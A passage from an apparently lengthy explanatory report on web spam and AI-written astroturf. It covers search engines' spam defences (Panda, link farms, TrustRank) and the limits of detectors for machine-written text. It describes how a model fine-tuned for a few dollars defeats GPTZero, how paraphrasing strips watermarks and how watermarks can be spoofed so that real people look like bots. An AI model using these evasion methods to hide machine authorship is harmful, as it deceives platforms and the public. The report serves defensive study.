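| Off-topic comments | One message went to every blog | Copy phrases from each post |
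| Heavy repetition | Repeating a search term raised the page's score | Repeat less, and lose some of the gain |
| Improbable wording | Words came at random from a dictionary | Copy real sentences or pay a writer |

Most of these changes took a programmer an afternoon. Toning down repetition meant losing some of the ranking benefit it provided, and rewording required somebody to do the writing.

Copied text passes every test of wording because a person wrote it, but shingling can catch it. Text that a person writes to order passes both kinds of test, and content farms bought it in bulk. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Google demotes ‘low-quality’ websites in search overhaul* (2011), the American company Demand Media was producing thousands of articles a day. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) names eHow, a site of how-to articles,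 as a content farm. The content farms avoided all of the 2006 signals without trying to, for the price of a cheap freelance article.

Search engines do not publish how well each signal performs from year to year, so the evidence that these signals became less effective is indirect and comes mainly from what Google, the largest search engine, did next.

### Judging whole sites

Google launched the Panda update on 24 February 2011. According to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), it noticeably affected 11.8 percent of American queries and targeted sites that copied from others or were "just not very useful". Panda lowered the rankings of whole sites or sections instead of single pages. Ten thousand dull articles on every subject that people search for are much better evidence about a publisher than one dull article.

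Google supported Panda with data the update had not used. A week earlier, it had released a Chrome extension that let people block sites from their results, and Panda pushed down 84 percent of the several dozen most-blocked sites. This shows that Panda found many of the sites people disliked, but it does not measure false positives, because Google did not report how many unblocked sites also fell. In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language users worldwide and began using the blocking data in some cases where it had high confidence. Content farms can improve their grammar more easily than they can stop annoyed readers from blocking them.

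Panda also showed a limit of duplicate detection. Soon after its launch, many site owners complained on Google's help forum that sites that had copied their articles now outranked them. Shingling can be used to find pages with the same text, but not to determine which page came first.

Spammers responded to site-level judgement by exploiting the reputations of established sites. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) describes policies, announced that month, against two versions of this. In one, a spammer buys an expired domain, such as a former medical site, and fills it with casino pages. In the other, a respected site publishes somebody else's pages with little oversight, and they rank on the site's reputation. Either way, the spammer has to buy a domain with a history or make a deal with a publisher that has a reputation to lose.

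### From automation to purpose

Google's old spam rules prohibited automatically generated content. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google relaxed that rule. In April 2022, Google spokesman John Mueller said that text from machine learning tools was "still automatically generated content" and so against the guidelines. In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced that appropriate use of AI was acceptable and that automation was spam only if its main purpose was to manipulate rankings.

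A marketer called Jake Ward took the list of pages on Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials, and had AI write about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup called Causal. He boasted about the scheme in public in late November 2023 and claimed 3.6 million visits. The articles copied Exceljet's choice of subjects but none of its sentences, so duplicate detection had little to match. Outside estimates put Causal's traffic at about 610,000 visits in early October and 190,000 by mid-December. The drop may reflect the attention Ward drew as much as any automatic detection.

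In March 2024 Google replaced the old rule with a policy on "scaled content abuse", which covers making many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, "no matter how it's created". Google explained that it was no longer always clear whether low-quality content had come purely from automation. The new policy doesn't depend on that distinction, so the same rule now applies to language models, the content farms' human writers, and mixtures of the two.

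Purpose is no easier to observe than authorship, however. Google has never published a number of pages or a rate of publication that counts as abuse. Its automatic system, SpamBrain, demotes sites without notice, while human reviewers notify the owner, who can appeal. Google also employs people to rate search results to check its systems. According to Rijo, Google instructs these raters to give the lowest rating to a site full of mass-produced, worthless pages after looking at several of them, even if they cannot tell how the owner made the pages.

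Raters cannot test whether an opinion is useful, so a platform that adopts the same rule against astroturf has to infer the purpose from the number of posts and who is behind them. Google's spam policies now also cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results, which planted opinions can do as well as planted facts.

### The August 2026 spam update

Google retunes its spam systems several times a year and announces the larger changes. *Google Begins Rolling Out The August 2026 Spam Update* (Southern, 2026) counts the August update as the third of the year. It applied to every country and language, and the rollout took a little over two days, from 18 to 21 August. Google did not say which kinds of spam it was targeting. *Google August 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) warns that any such update may also hit some innocent sites.

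The remaining evidence comes from outsiders who track how sites rise and fall in search results. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) relays reports that the update mainly caught mass-produced AI articles. *The August 2026 Google Spam Update* (Gabe, 2026), written by a consultant, gives the most detailed account and describes four anonymous sites that lost much of their traffic. The first combined AI-written pages with pages that software had filled in from a template, in a field where bad advice can do serious harm. Gabe also notes that Google handles link spam in separate updates, so this one must have concerned content.

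Four cases are weak evidence. Gabe, who sells help to sites that have lost their rankings, found them through his own searches and through companies that contacted him after a fall. He did not compare them with sites that had just as much AI text but kept their rankings. If most large commercial sites now publish some AI text, most of the sites that fall in any update will have some, whatever the update was aimed at. The cases are consistent with Google still being able to find mass-produced text, but they cannot show how much it missed or how many honest sites it demoted.

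The next update came within weeks. Rijo (2026), in *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*, reports that it finished on 8 October after 13 days and 16 hours, while the March update took 19.5 hours. Gabe describes these updates as patches for spam that has got past the main ranking system. Four in a year suggest that the system needs constant repair, but a search engine would have reason to issue them whether it was keeping up with spammers or losing badly to them.

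### What lasted

Duplicate detection is still in use more than twenty years after the German spammer. Google's current policies list copying other sites, changing the copy slightly with synonyms, and stitching together text from different pages, as the German script did. Google's reviewers also consider whether the same text appears on other sites when they decide whether a section of a site is the owner's own work. The method lasted because copying is the cheapest way to produce text in bulk, and a spammer who has to stop copying must pay for new text. Language models have cut that price to almost nothing. Duplicate detection still works well against people who don't bother to reword, and the Chinese-language spam on X shows that there are still a lot of them.

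Judging a site as a whole has held up better. Google says that it ranks mainly page by page, but it generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of the site. A spammer can easily improve one page, but to change what Google presumes about the site, they have to improve thousands of pages or take over a site that somebody else built up. Spammers do buy expired domains, which suggests that site-level judgement gets in their way.

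On a social network, the nearest thing to a site is an account with its history. Most of the coordinated accounts that Ichikawa and colleagues studied disappeared too soon to build up a history, and a platform can reasonably give accounts without one little weight. An organiser can get around this by buying older accounts, though many of them may not work, as IntelEye found. He can also have agents run new accounts quietly for months. Agents can write a plausible history for very little money, so the main drawback for the organiser is the delay.

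## Can the text still show that a language model wrote it?

Careless scripts left traces because they shuffled, copied or repeated words. A language model does none of these unless its operator is sloppy, so researchers now look for traces of the model itself. The best detectors find them reliably in a page of ordinary prose but do much worse on a post of a sentence or two. An organiser who spends a few dollars tuning the model can also make a leading commercial detector do no better than guessing.

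### Three kinds of detector

Developers train a classifier on texts by people and texts by language models so that it learns to tell them apart, often starting from a small open model called RoBERTa. Ntoulas and colleagues' spam classifier also learned from examples, but people chose its signals by hand. A classifier works best on text that resembles its examples and may fail badly on anything else.

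Probability tests need few or no examples. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and usually picking a likely one. People choose unlikely words more often. The test uses a language model to measure how surprising a text's words are on average, which is a much finer version of the three-word score from 2006. The tester rarely has the model that wrote the text and has to use another, so Binoculars, a widely used test, combines the scores of two open models.

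A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's provider adds to the text by slightly changing how the model picks its words. Anyone with the provider's secret key can check for it.

Every detector gives a text a score and classifies it as machine-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more machine texts. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

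### Long passages and short posts

Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors in 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words each, which 99 well-known writers had published before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as machine-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19. The researchers also showed three leading models five passages by one author and asked for something new in the same style. The detectors missed 10 to 18 percent of these imitations, and about a quarter of those in scientific writing. When the researchers asked the same models for a piece on the same topic with no author to imitate, the detectors caught almost everything.

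A detector with no false positives in 495 human passages could still wrongly flag about 0.6 percent of human texts, or 6,000 in every million. Free detectors can be far worse. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of a study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago, reports that an open-source RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged 30 to 78 percent of human passages. Jabarian and Imas also ran machine-written passages through StealthGPT, a tool sold for disguising them. GPTZero then missed around half or more in most genres, while Pangram's results barely changed.

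Astroturf is usually much shorter than these passages. An ordinary account on X gets 280 characters, roughly 50 words, and Chicago Booth reports that all three commercial detectors in the same study lost accuracy below 50 words. GPTZero only checks texts of at least 250 characters, according to *DACTYL* (2025), which presents a collection of machine-written texts for training detectors. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) calibrated a detector on the output of four language models and found that it did not reliably catch machine-written comments.

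Macko and colleagues measured the error rate of their pair of detectors on several labelled collections. The table compares the results for two of these collections with Epoch AI's.

| Study | Detector and text | Genuine text wrongly flagged | Machine text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram, 500-word passages | 0% | 0% (10% when imitating an author) |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero, same passages | 0% | 1% (11%) |
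| Epoch AI | Originality.ai, same passages | 4% | under 1% (18%) |
| Macko and colleagues | Two detectors combined, essays and news in 4 languages | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Macko and colleagues | Same pair, social media posts in 22 languages | 1.1% | 50% |

At the rates in the last row, if one post in a hundred were machine-written, about two-thirds of the flagged posts would be written by people. Macko and colleagues got these rates after ignoring the results from one of the two detectors in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, where it wrongly flagged more than 10 percent of human texts.

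### Tuning a model to sound like Twitter

In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) set out to imitate a moderately competent astroturf organiser. They took 11,000 human tweets on eleven contentious topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, and had language models write 505,159 posts on the same topics with the same stances.

Some of the posts came from off-the-shelf models, and others came from models that the researchers had fine-tuned by continuing their training on up to 2,000 random tweets from 2019. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model and took from ten minutes to three hours.

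Without fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote tweets that were too long, used too many emojis and rarely mentioned other users. Fine-tuning removed most of these traits. GPTZero was tested on sets of posts that were half human-written and half machine-written. It classified 94.5 percent of posts correctly when the machine-written half came from the ordinary GPT-4o, and 49.4 percent when it came from the fine-tuned version, which is no better than guessing.

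A classifier trained on the tuned model's own output was still 71.6 percent accurate, down from 99.9 percent for the untuned model. But an organiser would keep the tuned model private, so a platform would have no such training data at first. Classifiers trained on the output of ordinary models were 50 to 56 percent accurate. Training on the output of a similar tuned model helped more. For a small tuned version of Meta's Llama, accuracy was 78 percent with this kind of training data and 86 percent with the model's own output.

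Human readers were not reliable either. In a test with 250 people recruited online, participants judged 61 percent of tweets correctly when the machine-written ones came from the ordinary GPT-4o, and 54 percent when they came from the tuned version. A larger study published in PNAS in November 2026 had a similar result. According to SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026), its 1,122 participants identified the machine-written posts about the 2024 US presidential debate in 58.6 percent of comparisons. They tended to take negative posts for human ones, so an organiser can make machine-written posts harder to spot by giving them a negative tone.

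Paraphrasing hides machine authorship less well than tuning does. When Dawkins and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase human tweets, the trained classifier sorted 90 percent of posts correctly after one round and 94 percent after three. Accuracy presumably rose because each round replaced more of the person's wording with the model's.

### Watermarks

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed the best-known watermark design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. The model therefore chooses green tokens more often than chance would predict, but a reader sees nothing unusual. Where only one word fits, the bonus makes little difference, so predictable text carries a weaker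 mark.

Someone who holds the key can rebuild the lists and count. If G of a text's T tokens are green, and γ is the share that chance alone would make green, the test is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of surplus green tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of random variation in that number. Suppose γ is 0.25 and half the tokens turn out green. A text of 25 tokens, about the length of a short tweet, has a z of 2.9. A text of 200 tokens with the same proportions has a z of 8.2, which practically never happens by chance. About one in 300 genuine 25-token posts reaches 2.9, so a platform that used this threshold would flag more than 3,000 of every million such posts.

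A provider can make the watermark stronger by raising the bonus or shrinking the green list, though this makes the writing somewhat worse. With a generation method that compares several candidate continuations, Kirchenbauer and colleagues got an average z above 5 from as few as 35 tokens. So a short post can carry a usable watermark if the provider accepts the loss in quality.

Rewording weakens the watermark because new words fall on the green list only by chance. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) used a second, unmarked model to paraphrase watermarked text several times, with only a slight loss of quality. Shorter texts lost the watermark more easily, and at 50 or 100 tokens, the watermark test was close to guessing after repeated paraphrasing.

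They also ran the attack in reverse. They queried a watermarked model a million times to work out which of 181 common words tended to be green after which others, then helped people write sentences that tested as watermarked. An astroturf organiser could use this trick to make real opponents look like bots.

Most organisers would not need to attack the watermark. The software that picks the next token adds the bonus, which is not stored in the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, also controls that software and can leave the step out. Researchers have taught models to reproduce a watermark from their parameters alone, but whoever holds the parameters can train them further, which could remove it. The agents in the New York Times investigation ran on Chinese open models, so their text would not have carried an American provider's watermark.

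Even so, watermarks on closed models are spreading. Anthropic has stated that its Claude models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text, a Google watermark that also biases word choice. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to confirm this without the key. A published test for hidden watermarks found nothing in ten set-ups on a marked Claude model, although it worked on a small open model that Desyatirikov had marked. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern, but the model had refused some prompts more often than others, and Desyatirikov counted the result as inconclusive. A platform without the key has to rely on the provider for a detection service, and would need one from every provider whose models people use.

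An organiser can avoid all this by giving up the best closed models or by paying for a second model to reword their output. Neither is much of a drawback when the text is a two-line complaint about a tax bill.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on how much human and machine text differ.

Their measure of difference is the total variation distance, or TV. For any set of texts, such as all posts that contain an emoji, a model's post and a person's post each have some probability of belonging to the set. TV is the largest gap between those two probabilities over all possible sets. If 30 percent of a model's posts and 10 percent of people's posts contain emojis, TV is at least 0.2. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

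The texts that a detector flags are also a set. So the share of machine texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that flags 1 percent of people's posts can catch at most 21 percent of the machine's. Summing this limit over all false positive rates gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.68. For a detector to catch 90 percent of machine texts while flagging 1 percent of human ones, the TV must be at least 0.89.

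The theorem is not in dispute, but the pessimistic conclusion also depends on the assumption that TV shrinks as models improve. That is much harder to check because nobody can measure TV directly for real text. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after sorting all tokens into just five groups, and found that larger versions produced text closer to human text.

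Dawkins and colleagues' results suggest that a more powerful model helps an organiser who trains it to imitate people, but that power alone does not make text harder to detect. When half of a test set is human, TV is at least twice any detector's accuracy, minus one. The classifier was 99.9 percent accurate on the ordinary GPT-4o and 99.0 percent accurate on a far smaller Llama model, which implies a TV of nearly 1 for both. The larger model was no closer to human tweets. Companies train their chatbots to be helpful, which is a different goal from sounding like a random person on X. After tuning, the larger model was harder to detect, at 71.6 percent against 83.8 percent, which puts its TV at 0.43 or more.

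### Many posts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but replied that it applies to a single text. Someone checking whether a Twitter account is a bot can read all its posts. If machine and human posts differ at all, the TV between n machine posts and n human posts rises towards 1 as n grows. The number of posts needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is measured between single posts, so halving that TV means collecting about four times as many posts.

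Suppose a stylistic habit appears in 60 percent of a model's posts and 40 percent of people's, a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2. A guess based on one post is right 60 percent of the time. A guess based on whether the habit appears in most of an account's posts is right about 85 percent of the time with 25 posts and 98 percent with 101.

This example assumes that the posts are independent, as Chakraborty and colleagues' simplest version also does. Posts by one account on one subject are not independent, so a real detector would need more posts. The theorem also describes the best possible detector, which knows exactly how often people and the model would produce each text. Pooling posts helps only if the detector does better than chance on single posts, and GPTZero did no better than chance on the tuned GPT-4o.

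Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, tested how well detection works in practice. To get training data that looked like careful impersonation, they picked 6,326 active Reddit and Telegram users and had a model write a short description of each from old messages. Two open models then wrote replies at the points in discussions where those users had replied. For some replies, the models were also given the user's behaviour in five similar discussions. This produced 263,594 pairs of real and imitated messages in 17 languages.

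Existing detectors had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.70 on single messages. Classifiers trained on the new data reached 0.97. They scored 0.92 on messages under 50 characters and 0.99 on those over 150. Language made little difference, except for Chinese, where the best classifier fell to 0.73. Messages from the larger of the two models were slightly harder to detect.

The fox8 botnet provides a fairer test because the classifiers had never seen text from it. On single fox8 posts, the new classifiers reached an AUROC of only about 0.72. When the scores of each account's posts were averaged, the best classifier reached 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. Even at 0.97, if the scores of bots and people followed two bell curves of equal width, a platform that wrongly flagged 1 percent of people would catch only about 63 percent of the bots.

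The fox8 accounts were also easy to detect. They used 2023 technology, and researchers had found them because they gave themselves away. Trokhymovych and colleagues expect their classifiers to struggle against more advanced bots, and they warn platforms not to ban accounts automatically on this evidence.

Pooling posts by author can also spread an error. *PILOT* (2025) describes an experimental tool for customising social media feeds, which marks accounts whose posts look machine-written. It uses Binoculars, which needs at least 64 tokens, so the tool combines each author's recent posts and skips anyone with fewer than 280 characters. The result then appears on every post by that author for seven days. Its developers set the threshold low so that people in a short study would see some marks, which would be a poor choice for a real platform.

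A platform can also pool evidence across accounts. *Lost in Transformation*, an earlier paper by Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, found that simple measures of similarity no longer connected the messages of a model-written campaign. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, November 2026) presents a method that scores each message and then combines the scores by user, time window and topic. A burst of probably machine-written posts on one subject in one afternoon can stand out even if no single post does. Grimme planted GPT-written campaigns in real streams of posts, and the method recovered them clearly. In posts about the 2024 US presidential election, it found growing amounts of machine-written text and coordinated activity. Nobody has a list of the real campaigns in that data, so the election results cannot show how often the method was wrong.

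Each form of pooling puts a different burden on the organiser. He can defeat pooling by account by posting only a few times from each one, but then his accounts never build up the history that makes a platform trust them. Mixing in posts written by hand means paying writers. Pooling by account is little use for public comments to a regulator, because each name normally appears once, but pooling over the whole docket can still estimate how much is machine-written. If a detector flagged 10 percent of 20,000 comments, and its error rates matched those of Macko and colleagues' pair on social media posts, about 18 percent would be machine-written, though the regulator would not know which ones.

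Platforms have another advantage, which Dawkins and colleagues' experiment leaves out. Once a platform has caught part of a network by other means, it has posts from the organiser's private model and can train a classifier on them. It could then look for the same model's writing elsewhere. The organiser can respond by tuning a new model for $26 or less.

### Authorship does not prove deception

Even a perfect detector would only show whether a person or a language model wrote a message. Whether the message is astroturf depends on who organised it and whether that organiser is hidden, so a detector could flag a sincere person who wrote with a language model and miss a hidden campaign that used human writers.

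Paid people have written a great deal of astroturf. *DACTYL* includes tweets from Russia's Internet Research Agency among its examples of human writing, because the agency employed many people and mostly worked before language models were common. A detector trained on these examples will correctly classify state propaganda as human-written. Schoch and colleagues explain that such campaigns were still detectable because hired agents do not care about the cause, so many put little effort into varying their behaviour across the accounts they run. Their coordination exposed them, even though a test of authorship would have cleared them. Such a test also fails on cyborg propaganda, but for a different reason, since the text is machine-written and the people posting it are real.

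Many honest people also write with models. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) examined 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 and estimated, very conservatively, that machine-written text was marginal overall but reached 9 percent in some communities in some months. It was more common in communities for technical questions and emotional support, where most people posting presumably wanted help. Dawkins and colleagues add that models help people write in a language they do not know well. A detector may correctly flag an immigrant's polished comment on a housing rule as machine-written even though the comment is not fraudulent. Political campaigns that operate openly also use these tools, and *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports rising use without disclosure.

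False content does not stand out much either. In the fact-checked posts that Macko and colleagues studied, their detectors marked 1.36 percent of those rated false as machine-written, and 0.76 percent of those rated true. The second figure represents only about six of 786 posts.

Machine authorship is evidence of astroturf only as long as astroturf organisers use models much more than everyone else does. Suppose that one message in ten is astroturf and that models write 90 percent of the astroturf. If honest people use a model for 2 percent of their messages, 83 percent of machine-written messages are astroturf. If honest use rises to 30 percent, the figure falls to 25 percent, even with a perfect detector and no change in what organisers do. Google reached a similar point when it stopped treating automation as spam in itself.

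Text evidence is more useful after other evidence has raised suspicion. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), a study of the run-up to the 2024 US election, first looked for accounts that acted together and only then tested their posts for machine-written text. In validation, 87 to 97 percent of the posts its detector flagged were machine-written. Used this way, the detector helps describe how a suspected network works, but the case against the network does not depend on it.

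## How did the link graph expose search spam, and how did spammers respond?

Spammers can reword a page freely, but the pages of a link farm must link to the target page to raise its rank. Search engines collect these links along with the text, and the resulting link graph shows which pages link to which. Researchers searched the graph for patterns typical of link farms, and spammers learned to vary those patterns. Tracing where a page's rank came from worked better, because spammers could only fake that by getting links from honest sites.

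### What a link farm gains

PageRank gives every page a small score just for existing, because the random surfer may jump to any page. A link farm collects thousands of these small scores in one place. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best design for a farm with a single target. The farm's other pages link only to the target, the target links back to them, and any links the spammer can get from outside point to the target.

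Weikum and Spaniol, in *Web Spam*, a set of lecture slides, derive the target's score in a few lines. Let q be that score, N the number of pages on the web, c the damping factor (usually 0.85), and λ the rank that reaches the target from outside the farm. The target divides its score equally among the k farm pages, so each of them has a score of

cq/k + (1 − c)/N

The second term is the small score that every page gets. Each farm page passes its whole score to the target, less 15 percent. Adding those k contributions to the outside rank and the target's own small score gives

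q = λ + ck × [cq/k + (1 − c)/N] + (1 − c)/N = λ + c²q + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N

and solving for q gives

q = [λ + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N] / (1 − c²)

With c at 0.85, dividing by 1 − c² multiplies everything by about 3.6, including the rank from outside. (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina count λ before the 15 percent loss, so their formula has cλ in its place.) Even with no outside rank, 1,000 farm pages give the target a score of about 460/N, which is 460 times the average page's score of 1/N. Each further farm page adds a little under half the average page's score.

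Two spammers can both raise their targets' scores further by linking the targets to each other and removing the links back to the farm pages. The table gives the target's score as a multiple of an average page's score, assuming no rank comes from outside the farms.

| Pages in each farm | Target does not link back | Target links back | Two farms with linked targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 46 | 86 |
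| 1,000 | 128 | 460 | 851 |
| 10,000 | 1,275 | 4,595 | 8,501 |

In a lone farm, the target's score goes out to the farm pages and comes back, losing 15 percent on each step. In the alliance, it loses 15 percent once and arrives at the other target. Both targets nearly double their scores without adding any pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also modelled ten farms of between 1,000 and 10,000 pages. When every target linked to every other, all ten gained, and the smallest gained the most. When the targets linked in a ring, the largest farm scored lower than it would have alone.

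The size of a farm depends on what its owner can afford. A new page is almost free, but a domain name costs at least a few dollars. Castillo and Davison describe ranking methods that use this difference by treating all the pages in a domain as one point on the graph and ignoring the links among them. A farm of 1,000 pages on one domain then counts as a single site, so the spammer has to buy 1,000 domains to get the gain in the table.

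### The shapes that farms make

The best link farm design is easy to see on the graph because thousands of pages each have exactly one outgoing link, all to the same place. Across the web, the number of links per page follows a smooth curve. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork found points where far more pages than expected had exactly the same number of links, and the vast majority of those pages were spam. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina expected spammers to accept a slightly lower rank to make their farms less regular. They add that looking for such clusters often misses irregular farms, which are typical of the more skilled and higher-ranking spammers.

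In *Identifying Link Farm Spam Pages*, Wu and Davison (2005) looked for link exchanges. They marked a page as suspect if at least three other domains both linked to it and received links from it. Then they marked any page that linked to three or more suspect pages, and repeated this until they found no more. They ran 140 searches on Yahoo, and about 68 percent returned at least one suspect page in the top 200 results. About 9 percent had one in the top ten. Some of these pages may have been innocent, since four friends who all link to one another's blogs would also fit the pattern.

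Link farms also tend to appear quickly. Castillo and Davison cite a study in which sites gained and lost links at abnormally high rates while spammers were building a farm around them. Spammers can add links slowly instead, but then they wait longer for the income.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques*, a trade press reaction to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, objected that good link spammers no longer linked their own pages to one another and just got links from as many pages as possible. That is one person's remark, but it fits the arithmetic, since a spammer who gives up the links back loses nearly three-quarters of the farm's yield and has to make up for it with more pages or more outside links.

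### Who owns the pages

A single owner may run a link farm spread over many domains, and evidence other than links can show this. The sites may share one IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet), as the German spammer's 116,654 host names did.

Registration records can provide similar evidence. Registrars, the companies that sell domains, collect each buyer's name and contact details. Several hundred domains that one buyer registered in the same week are unlikely to be independent.

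Spammers can hide both kinds of evidence by renting space from several hosting companies and by registering domains under different names or through a service that conceals the buyer. This takes a little more money and trouble than running everything from one machine. Honest sites share machines too, because hosting companies put many small customers on one address. Common ownership is therefore a better reason to count a group's links as one link than to remove the sites. In an early remedy that Wu and Davison describe, if k pages on one host linked to the same page elsewhere, each link got 1/k of the usual weight. This did nothing about separate hosts that acted together.

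### Spreading trust from good sites

In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) looked for good pages instead of spam. They relied on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, which they call approximate isolation. Someone who writes a useful page has little reason to send readers to spam.

If trustworthy pages rarely link to spam, a search engine can start from a small seed set of pages that people have checked by hand and spread a score outwards along the links. This is called trust propagation. The score should fade with distance, since every step adds another chance of a careless link. It should also fade when a page has hundreds of links, because whoever made them probably took less care over each one.

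TrustRank does both with a small change to PageRank. When the random surfer gets bored, he jumps only to a good seed page. Farm pages no longer get a small score just for existing, so a thousand of them have no score to pass on.

They explain the method on a web of seven pages, of which pages 1 to 4 are good and 5 to 7 are spam:

- Page 1 links to 2, page 2 links to 3 and 4, and page 3 links back to 2.
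- Page 4 has one link, and it goes to spam page 5.
- Page 5 links to 6 and 7, and page 6 links to 3.

"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" chooses its seeds by running PageRank with every link reversed, which favours pages from which a surfer can reach many others. In its example, the top three were pages 2, 4 and 5. A human checker would reject page 5, so pages 2 and 4 became the seeds, and the surfer's jumps were split equally between them.

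After 20 rounds, page 2 scored 0.18, page 4 scored 0.15 and page 3 scored 0.12. Page 4's score came from its share of the jumps (0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075) and half of page 2's score, less 15 percent (about 0.076). Page 4's only link went to page 5, which received 85 percent of page 4's score, or 0.13. That one careless link put page 5, a spam page, above page 3, a good one. The checker had already rejected page 5, but the rejection had no effect because only good seeds enter the calculation. Page 1 scored 0 because it was not a seed and no page linked to it.

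### The test on 31 million sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on the search engine AltaVista's full index as of August 2003, several billion pages on 31,003,946 sites. They used reversed PageRank to rank possible seeds, but the top of the list was full of spam because spammers had copied the whole Open Directory, a large volunteer-run catalogue of websites, and the copies linked to an enormous number of good pages. The researchers dropped every site that no major directory listed, which reduced the top 25,000 to about 7,900. They checked the top 1,250 of these by hand and kept 178, each with an identifiable organisation behind it, such as a government body, university or company, so that the seeds would probably stay good for a while.

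"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" tested whether TrustRank ranked sites better than PageRank did. The paper sorted all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 buckets, each with 5 percent of the total PageRank score. The first bucket held 86 sites and the last held 5 million. Inspecting a sample of 50 sites from each bucket took weeks. Of those 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of the usable sites were spam. The paper then sorted the sites by TrustRank and divided them into buckets of the same sizes as the PageRank buckets.

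The top five TrustRank buckets had virtually no spam. Almost 20 percent of the sites in PageRank's second bucket were spam, and the share reached 50 percent in its ninth and tenth. Spam sites from PageRank's second bucket fell seven buckets on average under TrustRank, while good sites mostly kept their places.

The sample is small, since 20 percent of a bucket is at most ten sites, and the paper's first author labelled the sites and acknowledged the risk of bias. The method also helped much less further down the ranking. If a search engine had accepted only the top ten TrustRank buckets, 86 percent of the accepted sample sites would have been good, compared with 82 percent of the whole sample. It would also have rejected 45 percent of the good sites.

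More than a third of the sites, about 13.2 million, had no incoming links from other sites. They all scored 0, so the method could not tell the good ones from the bad. Gyöngyi and colleagues thought this mattered little to a search engine, because such sites rank low anyway.

The choice of seeds can also distort trust scores. Wu, Goel and Davison show in *Topical TrustRank* that the trust score is an average of separate scores for each topic in the seed set, weighted by the number of seeds on that topic. A page on a topic with few seeds therefore scores low however good it is. In their eight-page example, one topic has one seed and another has two. A page one step from the lone seed gets 0.060, while a page two steps from the nearest seed gets 0.085 because it receives trust from both topics. If the more distant page is spam, it outranks a good page closer to a seed.

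They computed a score for each topic and added the scores without weighting them by the number of seeds, which reverses the order of those two pages (0.173 against 0.152). On large crawls, their best version left up to 43.1 percent less spam among the top-ranked sites than TrustRank. They took their seeds from public topic directories, which cover far more subjects than 178 hand-picked sites but also contain some poor pages and some spam.

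### Where a page's rank comes from

TrustRank scores show how much trust reaches a page. A page with a low score may be spam, or it may simply be obscure. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a way to tell these apart by comparing a page's trust with its PageRank. If p is a page's ordinary PageRank, and p′ is its score when the surfer jumps only to known good pages, its relative spam mass is

(p − p′) / p

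An obscure page has both a low PageRank (p) and a low score for rank that comes from known good pages (p′). A page with a high p and a tiny p′, such as the target of a link farm, gets nearly all its rank from pages that no known good page supports.

Suppose a search engine knew every good page, and a target had 1,000 farm pages linking to it, plus rank from good outside sites equal to that of 100 average pages. Multiplied by 3.6, the outside rank contributes 360 to the target's score, and the farm contributes 460. The spam mass is 460 out of 820, or 56 percent. If the spammer gets ten times as much outside rank, the spam mass falls to 11 percent and the target looks ordinary.

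In a test on the same AltaVista index of 31 million sites, about 95 percent of the 25,000 sites that the method picked out were targets of very large link farms. It found only the largest farms. It also needs a much broader set of known good sites than TrustRank does, because an honest site also has a high spam mass if its links come from a part of the web with no known good sites.

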